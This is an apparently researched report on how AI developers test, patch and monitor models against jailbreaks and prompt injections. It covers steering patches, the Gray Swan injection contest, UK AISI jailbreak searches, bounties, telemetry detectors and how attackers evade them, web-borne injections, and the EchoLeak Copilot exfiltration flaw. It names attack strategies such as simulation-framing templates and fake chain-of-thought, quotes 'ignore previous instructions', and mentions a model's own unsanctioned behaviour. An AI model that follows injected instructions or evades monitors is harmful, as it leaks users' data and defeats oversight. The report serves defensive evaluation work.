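Retraining could also bring back old weaknesses, though the published injection and jailbreak tests show no sign of this. GPT-5.6 resisted all the old contest attacks, and OpenAI found no material regressions on old jailbreaks in Astra. Other safety scores have sometimes fallen from one version to the next. On difficult requests involving gore, the share of acceptable answers was 81% for GPT-5.3 Instant, 60% for GPT-5.5 Instant, 83% after two updates, and 77% for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In long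 simulated conversations about self-harm, the August model scored 90%, down from 97% for the version before it, although OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the model with real users. These tests don't involve jailbreaks, and OpenAI doesn't attribute the drops to any particular patch.

### Edits inside the model

Some researchers try to patch a model without retraining it. One method, activation steering, changes the model's internal activity as it runs to make it more likely to refuse. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured what else this steering changes.

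For each small open model, the researchers began with 50 harmful requests that it had answered. A language model wrote 19 variants of every request, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, which the patched model should also refuse. It also wrote 10 harmless requests that resembled the original, which the patched model should answer. Five kept the original's structure but asked for something innocent, and five used its alarming words in an innocent question. The researchers also tested each model on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

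| Steering method and model | Harmful request and variants refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, Llama 8B | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.07 points |
| CAST, Gemma 4B | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% | −0.52 points |
| AST, Gemma 4B | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | −17.20 points |
| AdaSteer, Gemma 4B | 18.2% → 87.6% | 98.8% → 86.7% | −4.00 points |
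| AlphaSteer, Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 73.2% | 99.2% → 95.8% | −10.29 points |

Both the exam and the innocent questions close to the patched request are needed to check a patch for side effects, because each test can miss damage that the other finds. CAST, which steers only when a prompt sets off certain patterns inside the model, barely changed the exam scores, but the models stopped answering about a quarter of the innocent questions. AlphaSteer lowered Mistral's exam score by ten points but had almost no effect on its answers to those questions.

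The damage depends heavily on the method. On Gemma, AST and AdaSteer blocked almost the same share of harmful prompts, but the model answered only 28.4% of the harmless neighbours with AST, compared with 86.7% with AdaSteer. AST pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt. The kind of mistake also differs. On Llama, AlphaSteer mostly refused innocent questions with the same form as the harmful one, and seldom refused those that only shared its words.

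The unpatched models already refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful prompts, even though each set came from a request that had worked. Small changes in wording often made an attack fail. Anyone who tests a patch on variants should therefore also run them on the unpatched model, to avoid crediting the patch with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

All the harmful prompts in this test, which the team calls PatchBench-Local, are close variants of the patched request, so the results do not cover other kinds of attack. The models in the main experiment are also far smaller than Astra or Gemini 2.5. Canesse and colleagues do not establish how the losses add up when a developer repairs many failures in the same model.

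## Competitions, bounties and government red teaming

The attackers that OpenAI held out of Astra's training still came from OpenAI. Outsiders may try attacks that nobody at the company would think of, so developers also enter their models in public contests, pay bounties for individual vulnerabilities, and give government testers special access.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, favours contests because models increasingly resist the attacks used in static tests. According to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, contests give a better idea of how well defences will withstand real attackers.

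### The Gray Swan contest

CAISI helped to analyse a contest that Gray Swan ran with several developers and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks and made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

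The organisers wrote 41 scenarios for agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the contestant controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox. The contestant tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

In most scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A model then scored the agent's reply on criteria such as whether it concealed the injection.

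Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Contestants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus in 13 of them. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have similar scores on a hard science exam, but only 4.8% of attacks on Kimi succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

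The most widely useful attack was a template that told the agent it was in a simulation. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 versions in the analysis came from one contestant. A smaller contest could easily have missed this person, which is a good reason to invite hundreds of contestants.

Contestants also used fake chain-of-thought attacks, the class that GPT-Red found inside OpenAI. These had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies analyzed, at 4.3%.

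### How the rules shaped the results

The prizes averaged about $86 per contestant, or less than $5 per successful attack. That may pay for a few evenings of trial and error, but hardly for months of work on a single attack. A small number of skilled people also disproportionately influenced the results.

In some ways the rules made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Contestants could read the conversation before writing the injection, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Gray Swan asked vendors to turn off their filters, so the contest tested only the models, most of which ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection.

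That goes too far, because other rules lowered the rates. The average includes beginners' failures, so an expert could succeed against Opus 4.5 much more often than 0.5% of the time. Attacks also counted only if they were hidden from the user, which excluded harmful actions such as sending a confidential file to a stranger and then telling the user, even though the file has still leaked. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those were also hidden, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus, less than a quarter of the harmful actions were also hidden, which suggests that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its official rate.

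Like GPT-Red, the contestants worked only on scenarios and goals that others had chosen, so someone who discovered an entirely new way to get text into an agent could not have submitted it.

### From stronger models to weaker ones

After the contest, Dziemian's team selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had first succeeded against.

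| Attacks that first broke | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that worked on the strongest model usually worked on weaker ones, but attacks that worked on weak models almost never worked on the strongest. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks must exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions to beat strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. Attacks on weak models can succeed with simpler tricks that strong models already resist.

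Differences in scenario difficulty may explain part of the pattern. Contestants broke Opus in only about a third of the scenarios, and these may have been the easiest. Attacks written for easy scenarios would succeed on most models, whatever weakness they exploited. Comparing models on only those scenarios would help show how much of the pattern is due to difficulty. The Opus row is also based on only 44 attacks.

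If the pattern is real, it is partly good news for developers of strong models. An attacker can practise on an open-weight model indefinitely without being banned, but the resulting attacks would seldom work on Opus unless the attacker adapted them.

It also affects what companies gain by sharing their defences. They can't always copy a patch from one model to another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes, for example, that classifiers that use a model's internal activity need separate training for each model. Sharing attacks is easier, since each developer can train its own model against them. The most valuable attacks to share are those that broke the strongest model, because they probably work on other companies' models too. But the strongest model's developer would learn almost nothing from the attacks on weaker models that it got in return.

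Gray Swan's arrangement doesn't solve this problem, because each partner company receives only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The attacks it may need most are those that broke a competitor's stronger model, and it doesn't receive them. UK AISI and CAISI receive all the attacks, so they are in the best position to warn a company when an attack on another company's model also works on its own models.

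The reruns also show how much chance can affect a test of a patch. Attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time on the same, unchanged model, but many failed. If an attack works half the time, a developer needs to see it fail five times in a row before the chance of getting that result with an ineffective patch drops to about 3%.

Attacks saved from a contest become a static test. For the Gray Swan test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from contests in the first months of 2026, before the model's release in September. Attacks rarely transfer to a stronger model, so Astra may have done well partly because nobody wrote these attacks to target it. A new contest against Astra would show how much this affected the result.

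### The UK institute's searches

UK AISI looks for universal jailbreaks in leading models, often with the developer's help. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says the institute has found them in every system it has tested. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Opus 4, by contrast, evading the classifiers made the answers much less accurate.

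| System | Expert time | What the institute found |
|---|---|---|
| First of two unnamed systems, 2024–2025 | 10 minutes | A publicly known method that got answers on biological misuse |
| Second system, released six months later | Over 7 hours | A new universal jailbreak for the same kind of request |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 6 hours | A universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hours, then days | A jailbreak for single exchanges, later extended to longer agent tasks |
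| GPT-5.6, by July 2026 | Often hours | Universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing |

The widely quoted fortyfold rise in the expert time needed to break a model comes from the first two rows. UK AISI warns that progress has been uneven. Some recent systems still fall to basic jailbreaks that anyone can find, and safeguards are usually weaker outside biology. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and the developer can't patch copies that other people run. The institute thinks the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

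Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran targeted red teaming in biology and cybersecurity and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The UK AI Security Institute still jailbroke the model within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including requests in long agent tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then patched its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the fix, according to the news report *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

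OpenAI searched GPT-5.6 much harder for universal jailbreaks before releasing it, using an automated search that took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. The company tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10.0% of the tasks, which fell to zero after further repairs.

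Four private red-teaming firms also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in each of its rounds of testing. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones. The fixes may well have stopped the reported attacks without removing the underlying weakness.

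The institute had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. For GPT-5.6, it could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and it immediately saw how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In earlier work on biology safeguards, OpenAI also gave it versions of models with some guardrails removed, and switched off certain defences so that the testers could study the others separately. An ordinary attacker would have to work out much of this by trial and error, and might lose several accounts doing so.

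For Astra, OpenAI again hired four private firms, and none found a jailbreak that met its criteria. The tests differed from the earlier ones, so this isn't clear evidence of improvement. To count for Astra, a jailbreak had to get the model to do things that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving the model's skills largely intact. OpenAI says the firms were told which safeguards had blocked an attempt, but doesn't mention access to the monitor's reasoning, which the testers of GPT-5.6 could read. It also doesn't say how many hours the firms spent.

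OpenAI's own searches of Astra, which did find new jailbreaks, are more informative. Systematic variations on old attacks produced no working exploits on its benchmark, so the earlier patches apparently blocked attacks similar to known ones but left other methods open.

OpenAI doesn't list UK AISI among the outside groups that tested Astra for jailbreaks. Up to 26 October 2026, UK AISI's blog had no headline about a search for universal jailbreaks in Astra or any other model released after GPT-5.6. In September, the institute published work on Astra's own unsanctioned behaviour.

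### Bounties

A contest ends after a few weeks, while a bounty programme can stay open for as long as the model is in use. Bounties also offer larger rewards. Anthropic's top payment of $35,000 for one universal jailbreak is almost as much as the Gray Swan contest's whole prize fund.

Anthropic has published the most detailed results from paid testers, who found one high-risk jailbreak of its January 2026 safeguards in about 1,700 hours. CNAS counts no universal jailbreaks in the same test. Both counts can be correct, because a high-risk jailbreak could leave some of the forbidden questions unanswered. The testers averaged 116 attempts an hour, so they probably sent many of them by script and tried far fewer separate ideas than attempts.

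These testers found less in 1,700 hours than the institute's experts found in six hours on GPT-5.5. The difference in hours doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguards were hundreds of times stronger, because the systems and the forbidden requests were different. The 1,700 hours are also the combined work of many people, who may have repeated one another's failed attempts. A team with practised methods may try a wider range of attacks in six hours.

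In July 2026, Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, that invites researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The announcement gives no figures for entrants, payments or jailbreaks found. Even a full list of jailbreaks would be hard to interpret without knowing how long researchers spent searching, since bounty hunters have little reason to report the weeks in which they found nothing.

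Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the security company 0DIN tested its collection of known jailbreaks on three Claude models and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN had finished testing. The decline shows that known jailbreaks stop working as models improve, but not that new ones have become rarer.

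### Scarce or only harder to find

If each attempt has a probability p of producing a jailbreak, and a tester makes r independent attempts an hour, the average time to the first success is

1/(p × r) hours.

A fortyfold rise in search time could therefore mean that jailbreaks have become forty times rarer, or that they are as common as before but each attempt takes forty times as long, perhaps because the tester has to get past several safeguards at once.

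The institute's figure also compares two different tasks. Testers spent the ten minutes finding and applying a published jailbreak, while the seven hours included inventing a new one. The first system would have been jailbroken in minutes even if no other jailbreak existed, and the second would be jailbroken quickly once somebody posted the new method online. Anthropic's severity scale accounts for this by giving a public jailbreak the full score for discoverability and a secret one that took months of specialist work a score of zero.

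The rise did not continue in the institute's later tests, where jailbreaking GPT-5.5 took six hours and jailbreaking GPT-5.6 often took hours as well. But these tests concerned cyberattacks, where safeguards have tended to be weaker than in biology. The institute's tools had also improved, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. If the tools got faster and the search still took hours, the defences may have improved too.

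The Gray Swan contest seems to offer more direct evidence on whether the supply of attacks is limited. The number of successes on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, whereas successes should have become less frequent as the weeks passed if contestants had been using up a limited supply. But Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates, so an old attack with one word changed counted as new. Contestants may therefore have run out of new ideas while still producing variants of old ones. A count of new techniques per week would show whether this happened.

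Developers could estimate how many kinds of jailbreak remain by having two teams search the same model separately. Ecologists use this approach to count animals. If one team finds a kinds, the other finds b, and m kinds appear on both lists, the total is roughly

a × b / m.

If two teams each find ten kinds of jailbreak and have five in common, the estimated total is about 20. If they have only one in common, the estimate rises to about 100. Such estimates would probably be too low, because red-teamers read the same papers and try similar things first. OpenAI could try to make one from the jailbreaks found by its own search, the four private firms and UK AISI, provided they agreed on when two jailbreaks count as the same.

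Until someone publishes such a comparison, the repeated rounds on GPT-5.6 are the best evidence. They suggest that jailbreaks aren't scarce, because the institute kept finding more even after a very large automated search and a series of fixes. But FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. Recombining published methods no longer seems enough against the best-defended models, though experts with better methods and good access still succeed.

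That is useful protection against novices, who would need far longer than the institute's experts. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, giving others time to prepare. Patching individual jailbreaks works less well against an expert team, because Anthropic often needs one to ten days to release an updated classifier, and a team that needs six hours per jailbreak could find several more in that time.

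## Telemetry: what monitoring of deployed systems catches and misses

UK AISI's experts jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, so attackers will probably find some jailbreaks that a developer's own tests missed. Developers search their telemetry, or usage records, to catch these jailbreaks in use. The records include the activity of real attackers, who choose their own goals and methods, but developers can detect an attack only if the records contain some sign of it.

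### What companies record

A developer that runs its own model has every prompt and answer. The business that builds an application on the model also knows what its tools did, such as which files they opened and where they sent data. David C advises operators to log enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean logging the model's full input and output, tool use and calls to other programs. Operators also need to know what normal use looks like so they can recognise anything unusual.

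Failed tool calls, which David C also wants logged, can reveal an attack that the attacker is still refining. Suppose an applicant tries hidden text in several versions of a CV, and one makes the recruiter's model call a calendar tool it has no permission to use. The call fails, but the log now shows an attempt to book an interview by a model that was supposed to score a CV. The operator can then respond before a version works. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the application leaves no failed calls in the operator's log. But attacks developed on weaker models seldom worked on the strongest one in Gray Swan's contest, so some of the refining may have to happen on the live product.

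Account history helps detect attackers because one attacker usually sends many messages. Suppose a classifier flags only one in ten of an attacker's attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. An attacker who makes 100 attempts from one account will be flagged about ten times, while an innocent user who sends 100 messages has about a 10% chance of being flagged at all. A weak classifier can therefore identify a persistent attacker, provided the attacker doesn't switch accounts.

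### How they search the records

Developers run live classifiers and also slower checks over stored conversations, which OpenAI calls offline detection. For Astra, OpenAI also improved how its safeguards use context from several conversations, to give them a better chance against someone who splits a harmful request across chats.

Some attackers automate the search for a jailbreak and send thousands of slightly different prompts, perhaps from many accounts. A monitor can look for similarities between them. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that groups messages with similar meanings. Once a group has five members, a language model reads a sample of them together and decides whether they amount to an attack. If so, the system blocks every later message that falls into the group. This cut the success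 rate of one automated attack from 77% to 0% and that of another from 80% to 9%. But attackers who adapted to the grouping succeeded up to 100% of the time. The monitor had no information about accounts, which a developer could add. Group blocking also blocks innocent people whose messages resemble the attacker's.

Another kind of monitor scores each message in a conversation for harmfulness, keeps a running total, and raises an alarm when the total climbs too high. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a test on 6,000 conversations, of which 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor missed 2,220 of these and raised an alarm in 523 of the other 3,474 conversations, so it raised an alarm slightly more often when no jailbreak succeeded (15%) than when one did (12%). Some of those 523 alarms may have been justified, if the conversations contained failed attempts. The monitor works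 only if an attacker's messages look more harmful as the conversation goes on, and in most of the successful jailbreaks they evidently didn't.

Investigators also compare accounts. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Security teams have traditionally judged attackers partly by how many techniques they use, but in this group the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Whether they worked through a chat window, a coding tool or an API also made no difference. The software that attackers had built around the model was a better indicator of how dangerous they were. The most dangerous attackers had set it up to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input.

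### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most people who use a model aren't attacking it, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles a billion messages and one in 100,000 is an attack. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. It would flag 9,900 attacks and about a million harmless messages, so only about 1% of the flagged messages would be attacks.

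| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmless messages | 999,990 | 998,990,010 | 999,990,000 |

Only about one alarm in 102 is real. If a person spent one minute on each alarm, the review would take nearly 17,000 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one harmless message in 100,000, a hundredth of the rate assumed here.

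Developers deal with this partly by adding a second, slower check. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, the remaining alerts would include about 9,800 real attacks and 1,000 false alarms, which is manageable. But its mistakes probably won't be independent. For example, a security student who pastes in a famous injection and asks how it works may well set off both checks. The literature review in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites detectors that flagged harmless prompts just because they contained words such as "ignore" or "system".

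Developers can also watch suspicious accounts more closely. If one message in 100 from a group of suspicious accounts is an attack, about 91% of the messages the same detector flags from that group are attacks. This is a good reason for OpenAI to give its monitors more context on higher-risk accounts instead of on everyone. But a careful attacker may never do anything that makes their account look suspicious.

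### Attacks the detector has not seen

The example optimistically assumes that the detector catches 99% of all attacks. Developers measure detection rates on attacks they know about, and the rate for unfamiliar ones may be much lower.

Akinrele and Gowda compared injection detectors, ranging from simple ones that rely on word choice to neural networks, on familiar and unfamiliar data. The networks did best overall, but no detector was best in every setting. Akinrele and Gowda also stress that a good overall score can hide poor performance in use. A detector may rate attacks as more suspicious than harmless messages on average and still miss many of them once the operator raises the threshold to limit false alarms.

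Lists of forbidden phrases do worse because rewording defeats them. Ordinary antivirus scanning may not help at all. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 investigation of criminal forums, includes a PDF that contained no malicious code, only an English sentence with an instruction to send spreadsheets to an attacker. None of the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus products, flagged it.

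Some signals don't depend on how the attack works. An attacker who wants a company's files has to get them out, however the injection is written. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, recommends watching for unexpected file access and outbound connections, especially just after an agent reads external content. For jailbreaks, the equivalent signal is a harmful answer. A classifier that recognises instructions for a weapon can block them even if nobody knows how the user got the model to write them, unless the model has disguised the answer. Astra's monitors check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised activity and can stop it automatically. OpenAI built them mainly in case the model misbehaves on its own, but they might also stop an agent that is following an injection.

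These signals work best when an application performs a narrow task. A tool that only scores CVs should not need to contact an unfamiliar server, so even one such connection is worth investigating. But an office assistant may send files to new people every day, so the transfer of a stolen file could look normal. An attack that only changes the model's advice produces no unusual action. For example, Microsoft found hidden prompts behind "AI summary" buttons that told assistants to recommend certain companies. These prompts would leave nothing unusual in a log of file transfers.

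### Willison's objection

In October 2025, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described the defences of the new Atlas browser. Willison (2025) replied in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will find even an obscure way past the guardrails.

The arithmetic above, in which 100 of 10,000 attacks go unnoticed, understates Willison's objection to 99% detection, because an attacker can look for attacks that the detector misses. If every copy of an injection had an independent 1% chance of escaping the detector, a campaign of 1,000 emails would get about ten through and set off about 990 alarms. But a detector will usually classify the same text the same way, so the missed 1% may consist of particular attacks that get through every time. An attacker who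 finds one can send it to all 1,000 people without setting off an alarm.

But in the same post, Willison praised OpenAI's system for responding quickly to new attack campaigns. OpenAI can watch all its users' traffic for new patterns because that traffic passes through the company. He thought a new injection would still harm its first victims, but that a successful attack should work only briefly before OpenAI blocks it. Ordinary software firms often can't monitor attacks this way because their customers run the programs on their own machines.

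Both of Willison's points seem right. Central monitoring mostly protects people an attack hasn't reached yet, so it is most useful against an injection sent to thousands of users. One complaint or strange file transfer can lead staff to the injected text, and they can then search for other copies and block them. Monitoring does much less for a company that an attacker has singled out, because by the time anyone notices, the damage may be done and there may be no other victims to protect.

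### Injections on public web pages

Researchers without access to a developer's logs can search the public web for injections. In April 2026, Google published the results of searching Common Crawl, an archive that adds snapshots of two to three billion pages each month. Google first searched for well-known injection phrases, then used Gemini to judge whether the text was out of place on its page, and finally had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

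The real injections were mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant number of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the increase could be small in absolute terms, such as from 25 pages to 33.

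In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, which is close to the rate of attacks in the example above. Two other search services brought the total to about 15,400 injections.

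Many of these aren't attacks in the usual sense. In the Common Crawl data, the site's own operator wrote 81% of them, and only 2% came from users' comments. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers.

The injections also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, 13 models received pages containing them. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from the main article.

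Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections and that 99% openly try to replace the model's task. Part of this regularity must come from the search itself, because searching for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" finds injections that try to override instructions and misses subtler attacks that avoid these phrases.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined injections in its telemetry in March 2026. The largest group, 28.6%, only tried to make the model produce irrelevant output, while 14.2% tried to destroy data. These are shares of the injections detected by the company, which sells protection against such attacks, so they don't show how common the attacks are. One scam page tried to get approval from AI systems that check advertisements, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed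 system.

The low counts are good evidence that the public web isn't yet full of dangerous injections, but not about skilled attackers, who would have little reason to leave a well-known phrase on a public page. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private email, where an attacker can choose the victim. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

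### Threat reports and criminal tools

Developers' threat reports describe only attackers the developers have caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports over 40 networks since February 2024, including ones behind scams, covert influence operations and malicious cyber activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and selects the most notable and novel cases. Neither report can be used to calculate how often people attack these models.

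The reports also count misuse, which doesn't always require jailbreaking. A criminal may get help with a convincing business email just by asking. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts include only those with enough detail for a thorough analysis, so the total number of bans was higher. The share of these accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Attackers may have become more dangerous, as Anthropic thinks, but better detection of serious cases could also explain the rise.

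Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models during the period its September report covers, and it notes that safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do such work. The safeguards may well be part of the reason, but criminals also had little time to use Fable 5, which came out only in June 2026 and was offline for over two weeks soon afterwards. The count would also miss any attacker who got past the safeguards without setting off an alarm.

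Criminal markets give some idea of what may come next. Proofpoint found sellers offering tools that generate injections for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. It had seen little use of these tools in real attacks, and suspects that criminals have no strong reason to switch to them while tricking people still works so well. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

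Other sellers offer chatbots without safeguards, under names such as WormGPT and GhostGPT. The security company Rapid7 (2026) notes that outsiders have verified little of what GhostGPT can do. The creator of the original WormGPT shut it down in August 2023, but sellers still use the name. The advertisements are evidence that criminals want uncensored models, but they don't show how well the models work.

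### Where telemetry does not reach

Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machine, where the developer sees none of the prompts or answers. If a jailbreak for such a model becomes popular, the developer may learn of it only from a public forum. Even with hosted models, each company sees only the requests sent to its own models and their answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who use different models at different stages of their work. A request that looks harmless to one company might look suspicious next to what the same person asked another company's model.

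Developers therefore depend partly on outsiders. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of scammers in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers used ChatGPT for investment fraud, romance fraud and other schemes, and WhatsApp could see the part of the operation where they contacted people.

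Some business customers have agreements under which a developer doesn't keep their data. Live classifiers can still check that traffic, but nobody can search it later when a new attack is discovered. Anthropic's 30-day retention for Fable 5 allows such searches, but conversations more than 30 days old may be gone.

Account records can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic's September report describes a case in which criminals used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The requests appeared to come from a legitimate customer, whose good record would have made them look less suspicious.

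Other attacks may draw no complaint from users. Someone whose jailbreak works has the answer they wanted and probably won't report it. The victim of an indirect injection would complain but may never learn of the attack. In Gray Swan's contest, about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful actions stayed hidden from the user.

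## Case reports: vulnerabilities followed from discovery to repair

Victims may never notice an attack, but researchers who attack their own test accounts know when one has worked. Their published cases show that a particular failure was possible in a real product. If they also publish dates, readers can see how long the vendor took to respond and what it changed.

Case reports can't show how common such flaws are, because researchers publish the attacks that work and seldom mention the weeks of failures. Security firms that sell protection against such attacks found three of the four flaws described here, and they have a reason to publicise the most alarming ones. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July 2026. This may be because agents have many vulnerabilities, or because many more people are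 looking for them.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and files. It retrieves material that seems relevant and adds it to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A stranger can add text to that material by sending an email. Researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email could make Copilot leak other data from its prompt, and that the attack required no specific action from the victim. They named the flaw EchoLeak and called it the first "zero-click" vulnerability found in an AI product.

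According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finalised the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The repair took between 90 and 150 days, a range that reflects knowing only the months of the report and the patch. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw's identifier as CVE-2025-32711 and its severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

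The evidence that the repair works is Microsoft's statement that it has fully mitigated the flaw. Microsoft officially describes the flaw as allowing an attacker to use "AI command injection" to disclose information over a network. The description doesn't identify which part of Copilot failed, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft changed the model, a filter or the handling of links.

Microsoft also said nobody had exploited EchoLeak in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The claim is fairly credible because Microsoft can search the service's records. But a search for Aim Labs' version of the attack could miss attackers who exploited the same weakness in a different way.

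Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks seen in a dozen other products. Those attacks plant instructions that make a model collect private data and put it into the address of a link. The user has to click the link to send the data to the attacker, whereas EchoLeak needed no click. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for any system that can read private data, read text from strangers and send information out.

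Copilot needs the first two abilities to do its job. Its permission system checks whether the user may read a file, and in this attack the user does have permission. The system doesn't check whether a stranger's email may influence what Copilot does with that file. Aim Labs similarly said that an "underprivileged" email should not be able to relate to privileged data. A repair that closes one route for data to leave doesn't add this check, so an attacker who finds another route can exploit the same weakness again.

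### The email attack on ChatGPT's research agent

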